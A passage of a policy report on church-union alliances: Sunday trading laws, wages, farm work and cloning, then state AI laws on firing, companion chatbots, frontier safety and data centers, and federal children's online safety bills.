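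State laws did better, partly because they had support from labor. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), seven employees of a discount department store challenged their five-dollar fines for selling goods such as floor wax and a toy submarine on a Sunday. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that Sunday laws began as religious laws, and Maryland still listed its own under "Sabbath Breaking." But he concluded that their purpose was now to give everyone the same day of rest, citing the support of labor groups and trade associations for New Jersey's recent Sunday law. He wrote that a law doesn't establish a religion just because it "happens to coincide or harmonize with the tenets" of one.

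The unions' support therefore helped the churches in court as well as in the legislature. In *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that gave workers an absolute right to refuse work on their own Sabbath, because its main effect was to favor religion. Although the Court has since dropped the test it used in that case, a coalition that wants an AI law to survive a challenge would still be wise to put the unions' reasons in the text.

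More than forty states had fairly comprehensive Sunday laws in 1961, and most of them repealed or greatly weakened those laws in the following decades. Exceptions had already made some of the laws look silly. In the county where the seven employees worked, people could play slot machines on a Sunday but couldn't buy a stapler at a department store. Chain stores wanted to open on Sundays, and households where both adults worked wanted to shop at weekends. Unions probably had less reason to defend Sunday in particular, because the federal overtime law of 1938 had already made the five-day week normal.

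Churches lost more from repeal. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found in *The Church versus the Mall* (2008) that religious attendance and donations fell in states that repealed their Sunday closing laws. Some religious conservatives want the laws back. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *McGowan v. Maryland*, the Heritage Foundation has cited the case in arguing for uniform Sunday rest. Two of the foundation's researchers attended the New Orleans meeting on AI.

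### Germany's Sunday alliances

German churches and unions have a big advantage over American ones because Germany's constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest and "spiritual edification." They have also built permanent organizations to defend it. The Allianz für den freien Sonntag in Baden-Württemberg includes Catholic and Protestant workers' associations, the services union ver.di and the DGB, Germany's main union federation, according to its 2021 invitation. The idea came from Austria, where unions and churches founded an alliance in 2001. Groups in Germany, Poland and Slovakia copied it between 2006 and 2009, according to the Österreichische Bischofskonferenz's *15 Jahre Allianz für den freien Sonntag*.

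The churches brought the case that became the German alliance's best-known victory. Berlin had allowed shops to open on ten Sundays a year, including all four before Christmas. In December 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled that commercial interests alone couldn't justify opening on several Sundays in a row. DW's *Sacrosanct Sunday* (2009) reports that the judges cited workers' need for rest and social contact as well as their right to practice their religion. The ruling gave churches a quieter Advent and shop workers some December Sundays off, but Berlin's retailers believed they could still open on ten Sundays a year.

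Berlin's mayor, Klaus Wowereit, objected that nobody had forced shops to open or people to go shopping (The Local, *High court deems Berlin shop hours unconstitutional*, 2009). That is true of the owners, though they may feel they have to open if their competitors do. A shop assistant whose employer decides to open has much less choice, like the underpaid worker in *Rerum Novarum*.

The protection has lasted, but the alliances have had to keep defending it. A German federal court tightened the rules for special shopping Sundays in 2015, and Arbeitnehmerkammer Bremen's *Ausnahmen vom Bremischen Ladenschlussgesetz* (2025), a statement from a public body that represents employees, cites that ruling to argue that there should be few of them. In July 2026 the federal government announced plans to let bakeries and libraries operate longer on Sundays. The 16 states set shop hours, and the head of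 the chamber of commerce called the closing law "a relic of the past," according to Huang (2026), in *Germany’s restful Sundays under scrutiny as Chinese imports pile on pressure*. In Austria, ÖGB's *25 Jahre Allianz* (2026) credits the alliance with preventing the spread of Sunday work in shops. The ÖGB, Austria's union federation, helped found the alliance and is judging its own work, but most Austrian shops do still close on Sundays.

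### Shops without staff

Automation has recently given the German alliances a harder problem. In February 2026 Baden-Württemberg's parliament let fully automated shops of up to 150 square meters open around the clock on Sundays and holidays, except Good Friday, Easter Sunday, Pentecost and Christmas Day. Intentionally or not, the exceptions amount to a concession to the churches but not the unions, since these shops have no sales staff who would get the day off.

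The alliance didn't accept the offer. The Allianz für den freien Sonntag Baden-Württemberg (2026) called the law unconstitutional on the day it passed. In August the Bündnis DGB und Kirchen Paderborn (2026), a group of unions and churches in another state, argued that workers should still care about automated shops because people have to stock, clean, repair and monitor them, and because they put competitive pressure on shops with staff.

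Both arguments seem right for now, but the first gets weaker as machines replace workers. The churches' argument about the character of Sunday doesn't depend on how many people a shop employs. If automation continues, unions will lose much of their reason to be in the alliance, while the churches keep theirs. An AI coalition could easily have the same problem, because rules about how software treats workers have no effect in a workplace that no longer employs anyone.

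### Poland's trading ban

In Poland, the union Solidarity, which had helped end communist rule in the 1980s, led the campaign to ban Sunday shopping. It collected 350,000 signatures for its bill, which needed only 100,000. The ruling Law and Justice party backed the ban, and the lower house passed it in November 2017 by 254 votes to 156. The law allowed two shopping Sundays a month in 2018, one a month in 2019 and almost none from 2020. Poland's Catholic bishops complained that the bill didn't go far enough, because they wanted everyone to be free from Sunday work, Catholic News Agency reported. But they welcomed the law when it took effect in March 2018, according to PBS's *Most stores shut in Poland as Sunday trade ban takes effect*.

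Shop workers got most of their Sundays back. The Church got a public endorsement of its view of Sunday but no visible revival. By its own count, the share of Catholics obliged to attend Mass who went weekly fell from about 38% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, although the pandemic accounts for much of the drop.

The ban is still in force, with eight shopping Sundays a year. Rzeczpospolita's *Sklepy znów będą otwarte w niedzielę* (2026) cites a survey in which 60.5% of Poles wanted more, though one of its sponsors, Shopfully, makes its money by promoting shops. A new bill would allow two a month, but its opponents expect President Karol Nawrocki to veto it, so the ban may outlast the majority that passed it. The ban has also gained support from food chains, which have adapted to it, while clothing and electronics chains want it changed.

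Solidarity has also had to help enforce the ban. In September 2026 it asked shoppers for receipts from chains that were evading the ban, to pass on to prosecutors, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Robiłeś zakupy w niedzielę niehandlową* (2026). In Hungary, the Christian Democrats, a small party in the government, pushed through a ban in 2015, but the government repealed it the next year when it faced a referendum that it would probably have lost.

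### Wages and farm work

In February 1919 a committee of American Catholic bishops issued the *Program of Social Reconstruction*, written by John Ryan, a priest and economist. It called for minimum wages, an end to child labor, a role for workers in managing companies, and public insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age. Ryan had already helped draft Minnesota's wage law, and another priest, Edwin O'Hara, had led the campaign for Oregon's and then chaired the commission that enforced it.

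Unions were less enthusiastic. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, opposed a legal minimum wage for men because he feared it would become the maximum and give workers less reason to join a union. Congress didn't set a federal minimum wage until 1938, nineteen years after the bishops' program, and the law owed more to the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt and the garment workers' leader Sidney Hillman than to the Church. Ryan's main contribution was to make a legal minimum wage respectable among Catholics, who were a large part of Roosevelt's coalition. The law is still in force, though Congress hasn't raised the minimum since 2009.

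Baltimore has a clearer case of joint action. In the early 1990s pastors there noticed that people with jobs were eating at church soup kitchens. BUILD, a network of mostly Black churches, joined with the union AFSCME to demand that companies with city contracts pay enough to live on. In December 1994 the city agreed to a wage floor that started at $6.10 an hour, when the federal minimum was $4.25. The law covered few workers, but more than a hundred cities and counties later passed similar laws. The churches wanted fewer hungry families, the union wanted to stop the city from replacing its members with cheaper contractors, and the law partly achieved both aims.

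The farmworkers had to force employers to agree to contracts before they could change the law. In 1965 grape pickers in Delano, California, went on strike, and Cesar Chavez's union soon asked shoppers across the country to boycott grapes. Protestant ministers from the California Migrant Ministry worked for the union full time, and congregations elsewhere helped spread the boycott. Growers signed contracts in 1970 after a committee of Catholic bishops mediated. Congress had left farmworkers out of the main federal labor law in 1935, which helped them because that law's later ban on pressuring stores to drop a product didn't apply to them.

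The Teamsters then signed rival contracts with many of the same growers, which made another union one of the farmworkers' biggest obstacles. California's Agricultural Labor Relations Act of 1975 settled most of this conflict by giving farmworkers secret-ballot elections to choose a union. Growers supported it partly because they were tired of boycotts. Governor Jerry Brown made a Catholic bishop, Roger Mahony, the first chairman of the board that ran the elections. The law gave the churches the peaceful settlement they had asked for and is still in force, but the workers' contracts proved less durable, and the farmworkers' union has shrunk to a small fraction of its size in the 1970s.

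### Two failures

After the Supreme Court struck down two federal child labor laws, Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment in June 1924 that would let Congress "limit, regulate, and prohibit" the labor of anyone under eighteen. The unions backed it, but Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston campaigned against it, and Massachusetts voters rejected it by about three to one in an advisory vote that November.

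O'Connell and many other Catholic leaders feared that Congress would use such a broad power to interfere with parents and schools. He wasn't defending child labor, which the bishops' program had condemned five years earlier. The fear had some basis in 1924, because Oregon had recently voted to require nearly all children to attend public schools, and the Supreme Court didn't strike that law down until the following year. Manufacturers and farm groups also spent heavily against the amendment, so Catholic opposition doesn't fully explain its defeat. Ryan supported the amendment, which put him at odds with much of the hierarchy.

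By 1937, only 28 of the required 36 states had ratified the amendment. The next year Congress banned most child labor in an ordinary statute, with exceptions for much farm work and for many children working for their parents. Those exceptions answered the main objection, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1941.

Religious conservatives allied with some of their usual opponents against human cloning. Catholic bishops and evangelicals objected to creating and destroying embryos. Judy Norsigian, a feminist health activist, worried about companies that would pay women for their eggs. Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing critic of biotechnology, objected to turning human life into a product. The House passed a ban in 2001 by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003 by 241 to 155.

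Neither bill passed the Senate. The House's ban covered both cloning babies and cloning embryos for medical research. Dianne Feinstein and Orrin Hatch offered a narrower bill that banned only the cloning of babies. Religious conservatives preferred no law to the narrower bill, because they thought it would approve creating embryos in order to destroy them. Neither side could find 60 votes, and by 2005 the effort had stalled, even though nearly every senator opposed cloning a baby.

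### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known explanation of these partnerships in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists made the moral case in public, which let politicians side with the bootleggers without embarrassment.

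Yandle's account is most useful for explaining the details of a rule. In 1977, environmentalists wanted strict limits on pollution from coal plants, while eastern mining companies and the miners' union wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. The law Congress passed pushed new plants to install expensive smoke-cleaning equipment even if they burned the cleaner coal. The mining companies and the union, which had money at stake, had cared more about how the rule worked, and the public paid extra for clean air.

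The Acton Institute, which promotes free markets from a religious perspective, made a similar complaint in *Poland's Sunday shopping ban* (2017). It took the bill's many loopholes as a sign that the government cared more about winning Solidarity's political support than about honoring Catholic tradition. That may be right about the politicians, but it doesn't make the law bad. A cashier who wants Sundays with her children has a personal interest in the ban, and that is a good reason for it.

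Yandle's account may also help explain why the proposed cloning ban failed. Hardly anyone stood to make money from a ban, while biotechnology companies and patients hoping for treatments had a lot to lose, and a coalition with only moral motives tends to lose interest before its opponents do.

### Why some alliances won

The successful alliances asked for narrow measures that were hard to reinterpret, such as a closing time or an hourly wage, so neither partner had to fear how the other would use them. The child labor amendment would have given Congress an open-ended power, and each group imagined the use it feared most. The Pro-Human AI Declaration avoids this problem mainly because it has no legal force. A bill that gave a federal agency general authority over AI could easily divide evangelicals from unions in the same way.

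They also needed a way to force the other side to give in. German churches could rely on the constitution, Solidarity had a friendly governing party, and the farmworkers had a boycott that cost growers money. Public sympathy alone doesn't explain their success, because the cloning ban had it too.

Laws lasted longer when an organization had a reason to keep defending them. Germany and Austria have standing alliances that defend their Sunday laws, while American Sunday laws had no comparable defenders after unions moved on. This is the condition American churches and unions seem furthest from meeting on AI.

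### A human decision in firing

A rule requiring a human decision in firing meets the first condition well. Bishops and unions already want people to be responsible for such decisions, and the rule has an obvious secular purpose. But its exact wording matters a lot, because most American workers are employed "at will," meaning an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none.

| Version of the rule | What unions get | What churches get |
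|---|---|---|
| The employer must say that software was involved | Information, but no way to use it | Very little |
| A manager must approve each dismissal | A short delay | A responsible person, at least on paper |
| A manager must hear the worker and give written reasons | Evidence for a grievance or lawsuit | A hearing for the worker |
| The employer must also show a good reason for the dismissal | The protection that most union contracts already provide | A fair outcome as well as a hearing |

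The third version looks like the best joint demand. The fourth would give workers more, but it would end at-will employment, and businesses would fight it far harder than a rule about software. It would also apply to the Catholic Church, a large employer that is supposed to be part of the coalition. In *NLRB v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979), the Church persuaded the Supreme Court that the federal labor board had no authority over teachers in church schools. Catholic hospitals and schools might want an exemption here too. Unions could probably accept one for clergy and religion teachers, but not for nurses.

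The obvious counteroffer from industry is the first version, which requires notice but no hearing. Colorado's retreat to public notices suggests that legislators would find it attractive. Churches and unions would then have to decide whether to accept the notice requirement and push for hearings later, or hold out as the opponents of cloning did. Accepting is probably better if the law leaves room for stronger rules later, since Baltimore's small wage law led to many others, but it would be a mistake if the law also barred cities and states from going further.

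The coalition would have more trouble getting employers to agree, because few of the exposed workers have a union and shoppers can't easily boycott a company's personnel software. Even a strong agreement would leave displacement mostly untouched, since a manager at an insurer could hear every claims clerk, write each of them a thoughtful letter, and still replace them all.

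## What have the states passed, and whose demands got through?

In September 2026 California became the first state to ban employers from relying solely on software to fire workers. The ban is close to the rule that churches and unions could most easily defend together, but unions seem to have won it without much help from churches. Family and religious groups have pushed hardest for rules on companion chatbots, which have passed in Georgia, Idaho and other states where unions are weak. Unions and religious groups have each been getting their own laws, often in different states.

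### How many laws?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and 144 became law, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. In 2026, they had introduced 1,561 bills in 45 states by March, according to a copy of the firm's tracker that Longterm Wiki (2026) saved.

Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only the bills most likely to put direct duties on companies. It counts 210 such bills in 2025, of which legislatures passed 20. A law that sets up a study committee would add to MultiState's total but not to this one. The smaller number is a better guide to what a coalition could win, and it suggests that most of the 144 laws require little of AI companies.

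Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had passed 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. The full-year totals for 2025 were 159 AI laws and 37 data center laws.

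Trump's executive order, which threatens states' broadband money, may explain some of that drop, but the evidence is weak. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States that hadn't passed one had more broadband money at stake on average, but that difference reverses if California, which usually acts in September, is counted among the states that had.

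The order may have had more effect on which subjects states chose. Legislators were very active on child safety and data centers, which it left to the states, though Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn attention anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which would have covered hiring software, almost disappeared after Colorado weakened its own.

### Chatbots and children

Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so roughly one in nine became law, about the same rate as for all AI bills in 2025. Counting states is more informative, because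 several legislators in one state often file versions of the same idea. More than a third of the states that considered a chatbot law passed one.

The number of states with companion bot laws depends on what counts as a companion. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists only twelve states, including California and New York. Democrats run eight of the twelve. Brennen found that Republican bills were more likely than Democratic ones to require strict age checks and parental oversight.

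California's SB 243 was one of the models for these laws. Megan Garcia, who later attended the New Orleans meeting, testified for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The law requires companies to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours to take a break.

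Some child safety groups had turned against SB 243 by then because they thought the technology industry had watered it down, according to Rogers (2026). They preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could amount to a ban on minors using these products.

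A year later he signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. It requires companion chatbot companies to write assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It also adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. The child safety groups still don't have the ban they wanted, but they got much more than they did in 2025.

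Limits on AI therapy are a smaller success. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that stops companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and the state's association of social workers campaigned for it. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, SB 903, which would stop companies from claiming that a companion chatbot is a therapist.

Florida has been less successful, though its Republican governor wanted a law. In December 2025 Ron DeSantis proposed parental controls on chatbots, a ban on AI therapy, limits on insurers who use AI to deny claims, and local power to refuse data centers. The package covered most of what a religious and labor coalition might want, although most unions oppose DeSantis. The state Senate passed a chatbot bill by a wide margin, but House leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government, and Florida was not among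 Tobey and colleagues' twelve states in September.

### What unions won

On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed the unions' main AI bill, SB 7. It would have limited how employers use software in hiring, promotion, discipline and firing, and required them to notify workers about it. Newsom said he shared the sponsor's concern but objected that the bill would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools," HR Dive reported.

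The bill's successor, SB 947, became the firing law of September 2026. Employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. The law also forbids employers from using software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union, and then punishing them for it. Unlike SB 7, SB 947 doesn't cover hiring.

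Newsom signed several other union bills that month. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the most important ones with their sponsors:

| Law | What it does | Union sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 951 | Makes employers tell workers more about layoffs that AI causes | Labor Federation |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data | Labor Federation and Teamsters |
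| AB 1979 | Keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals | California Nurses Association |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | California Federation of Teachers |
| AB 1609 | Makes businesses provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request | Communications Workers |

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who takes patient calls at Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice and struggles with software that scores her empathy. AB 1883 addresses this complaint, but employers may try to stretch its exception for tools that ensure safety.

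Unions won seven of their nine priority bills, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Labor leaders had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, and he visited South Carolina, an early primary state, that same month. The narrower text of SB 947 may have mattered too, and it's hard to separate its effect from that of labor's threat. The threat was credible because unions matter a lot in Democratic primaries. California's churches have no comparable influence over a Democratic governor.

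The Teamsters have done worse on driverless trucks. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, both times by large majorities. Newsom vetoed both bills, saying that the state's motor vehicle regulators already had enough authority. The Teamsters also opposed a 2024 Kentucky bill allowing driverless vehicles. The Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, vetoed it, but the Republican legislature overrode him.

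Some worker protections don't depend on strong unions. Illinois changed its civil rights law to ban employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring, promotion or firing, and to require notice when they use AI for those decisions. The changes took effect on January 1, 2026, and cover all job applicants, whether or not they belong to a union. But they target unfair selection, so an employer that replaces an entire department with software would probably not break the law.

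Laws on digital replicas have passed even more easily. Tennessee's legislature approved the ELVIS Act in 2024 with no votes against it. California passed two replica laws that year with SAG-AFTRA's support, and CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reports that the state enacted more in 2026. Record labels and famous performers want these laws as much as ordinary actors do, so unions have allies within the entertainment industry that insurance clerks can't expect to have in theirs.

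### Safety rules in three states

Laws on frontier AI have advanced only in states that Democrats control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois went further in 2026 and required yearly audits by outside firms. Connecticut adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

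California will also soon start certifying independent evaluators to work with AI labs, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

Safety groups and a few sympathetic companies did most of the work on these laws. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53. Unions have occasionally helped, as when SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom in 2024 to sign SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that he vetoed.

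In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made frontier developers publish plans for protecting children and preventing catastrophes. Combining the two was a sensible way to appeal to both family groups and safety groups, but the bill failed after the White House told legislators that it opposed it.

### Data center moratoriums

For about fifteen years, most state laws on data centers gave them tax breaks, but that has changed quickly. Oklahoma now requires utilities to charge large data centers the cost of serving them, and Idaho limits where they can get cooling water. New Jersey passed three laws in July 2026 to protect other customers from rising bills, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from environmental advocates. Neither party has had much trouble with laws like these, since building trades and neighbors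 can both accept them.

Temporary bans are much harder to pass. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reported that by July 1, lawmakers in 15 states had considered them and none had taken effect. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one.

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, although she thought a moratorium was "appropriate." She objected that the bill lacked an exemption for a $550 million project on the site of a closed paper mill in Jay, and wrote that she would have signed a bill with one (Maine governor's office, 2026). The project's developers had promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

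Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, disputed almost all of this. She said that some of the project's permits were for an earlier plan that wasn't a data center, and that the town learned about the data center only after she had introduced her bill. Mills had written that the town spent two years working on the project. The House voted 72–65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the necessary two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*).

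Unions also mattered here. Graham Platner, who was running against Mills for the Democratic Senate nomination, often warns that AI will hurt workers, but he didn't criticize the veto. The Maine Building Trades, which had helped his rise, opposed the moratorium, according to Bangor Daily News' *Janet Mills defends data center ban veto* (2026).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed her own one-year pause on new data centers by executive order in July. It covers those over 50 megawatts, while the legislature's bill would cover those over 20, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). The bill would also require developers to get a third of their energy from renewable sources. It was still on its way to her desk on December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. The other statewide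 pause, in Texas, also came from a governor's order. A governor can end such an order without the legislature, so it offers opponents of data centers less security than a statute.

### What gets a signature

The record for each kind of demand looks like this:

| Demand | What states have passed | Who controls those states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on companion chatbots | Laws in 14 states in the first half of 2026 | Republicans in eight, Democrats in six |
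| Making data centers pay their own power costs | Laws in several states, including Oklahoma and New Jersey | Both parties |
| A human decision in firing | One law, in California | Democrats |
| Safety rules for frontier AI | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Democrats |
| A moratorium by statute | Bills in Maine and New York, neither of them law by December 2 | Democrats |

Governors have mostly rejected bills that would have kept a product off the market or stopped a particular project, such as AB 1064, the truck bills and Maine's moratorium. SB 7 is an exception, since Newsom's complaint was about paperwork. Hochul's pause shows that a governor will sometimes stop construction when enough voters are angry about it.

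A veto in California has often led to a narrower law within a year. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047, SB 947 followed SB 7, and Adam's Law followed AB 1064. The truck bills are an exception, probably because there's no obvious compromise between having a driver and not having one. A coalition that would accept a narrower law should therefore expect to lose once and keep its members together for another session.

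The technology industry mainly complains that companies now face different definitions and duties in each state. CCIA wants a national standard instead. Twelve slightly different chatbot laws are inconvenient for companies, but they have a lot in common. All the ones passed in 2026 require reminders that the user is talking to a machine, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The conservative Institute for Family Studies views the state laws more favorably in *Patchwork or Consensus?: State AI Policies Reveal What Americans Want* (2026).

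### Has anyone backed the same bill?

It's hard to find a state AI law that a religious body and a union campaigned for together. The California Federation of Labor Unions names only unions as sponsors of its bills. Churches may have written letters of support, but they don't seem to have done much of the work.

The most promising bills reserve a job for a person. Requiring a therapist, teacher or doctor to be human protects someone's work, and also the relationship that religious critics don't want machines to replace. Both parties have passed laws of this kind. In the first half of 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Bishops and nurses could both testify for a bill like that, but church employers might be less keen on some others. California's rule that school employees must be people applies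 only to public schools, so Catholic schools haven't had to decide whether they want it.

Churches could also help unions most where unions are weakest. California's labor federation didn't need churches' help to get SB 947 signed. A union in Georgia or Idaho would need allies whom Republicans trust, and legislators in those states have already listened to parents about chatbots.

### What makes a law bind

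A law that binds a company has to settle who must comply, what sets off the duty, what they must do, how anyone can tell whether they did it, and who can punish them. California's firing and chatbot laws answer these questions differently:

| | Firing (SB 947) | Companion chatbots (SB 243 and SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Employers | The company that offers the chatbot to the public |
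| What sets it off | Relying solely or primarily on software to discipline or fire someone | Offering a companion, with extra duties if the user is a child |
| What they must do | Have a person corroborate the decision | Disclose that it's AI, respond to suicidal users, limit children's use |
| How anyone can tell | Notice to the worker, and a description of the data on request | Written risk assessments and independent audits |

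If scoring software recommended dismissing forty warehouse workers and a manager skimmed the list and approved it, the workers would argue that skimming isn't corroboration. The company could answer that the manager weighed other things too, so it never relied "primarily" on the software and owed nobody a notice. A worker who gets no notice may never find out that software was involved. Churches and unions might seek a rule requiring a manager's approval or one requiring a proper hearing. SB 947 falls between the two, because it requires more than a signature but gives workers no right to be heard before they lose their jobs.

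The chatbot rules are easier to check because an outside auditor looks at the product itself. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that they also apply to whoever offers the chatbot, even if another company built the underlying model. A small app maker could therefore face more duties than the frontier developer whose model it rents. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define chatbots broadly, covering any service open to the public that mainly simulates human conversation, even if it isn't meant as a companion.

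The laws differ most in how they are enforced. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the state's AI companion law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Private lawsuits matter when a state's attorney general is busy or friendly to the industry. The 2025 version of the firing bill relied on the labor commissioner and public prosecutors to seek civil penalties, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes “No Robo Bosses Act”* (2025), so a dismissed worker would have depended on those officials to act.

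Few of the new laws have been tested, and nine of the twelve AI companion laws that Tobey and colleagues list don't take effect until 2027. The early cases mostly rely on older laws. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI under privacy and consumer protection laws. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* connects the case to the wider question of psychological harm. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday under federal civil rights laws, saying its screening software discriminated against him. In May 2025, a judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide case for applicants aged 40 and over.

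Lawsuits like Mobley's take years, and most dismissed workers can't afford one. Union members can ask a shop steward to demand the employer's data and file a grievance, so they will probably benefit more from SB 947 than the other workers it covers.

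## What does the fight over social media rules suggest?

Americans in both parties disliked social media long before they disliked AI, so the fight over social media rules is the best recent test of whether broad dislike of a technology leads to laws. Congress has passed one notable law to protect users. States have done much more, though judges have blocked many of their laws. The companies' biggest concessions have come from lawsuits.

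### Eight years of dislike

The anger spread in 2018, after news that a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent. By 2020, 64% of Americans told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, including 78% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Now 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but Democrats are more worried than Republicans.

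Despite that agreement, the parties disagreed about the remedy. Many Republicans thought the companies removed too many conservative posts, while many Democrats thought they left up too much misinformation, so a rule that pleased one side would have annoyed the other. The main complaint they shared was harm to children, which became much more prominent in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health.

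### The bill that passed and the bill that didn't

In June 2024 Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act. One of its most visible advocates was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. Meta, Google and Snap supported it. The House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

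The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is older and has more famous supporters. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care," requiring reasonable steps to keep their design from causing harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety in minors. Parents whose children had died lobbied for it, often carrying photographs. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but House leaders never brought it to a vote, and it expired that winter.

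Both bills had sympathetic victims, so sympathy can't explain why their outcomes differed. The Take It Down Act specifies what platforms must remove and by when. KOSA's duty was broad enough that each side could imagine the other abusing it, much as with the child labor amendment of 1924. LGBTQ groups feared that conservative state officials would treat material about gender as harmful, and several dropped their opposition only after the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general. House Republicans feared that a Democratic administration would use it against conservative opinions. Meta also lobbied against KOSA, so the bill's wording may not fully explain the outcome.

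A narrow bill can stall too. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue, but the House hadn't taken it up by mid-November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

In June 2026 the House did pass a weaker children's bill of its own, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) sets out how it differs from the Senate's:

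| | House: KIDS Act | Senate: KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must do | Have "reasonable policies" on certain harms | Meet a duty of care to prevent harms |
| Harms covered | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and alcohol | Also eating disorders, depression and anxiety |
| Main complaint from parents' advocates | Too weak, and might help companies in court | Few, since most of them want it |
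| Main complaint from free speech groups | Lets officials redesign places where people speak | The same, but stronger |

Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), but the two chambers still have to settle their differences. A different online safety measure, by Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, has the best chance this winter. It is part of the Senate's pending defense bill and would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. KOSA and the KIDS Act will both expire in early January unless Congress passes one of them first.

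### Privacy

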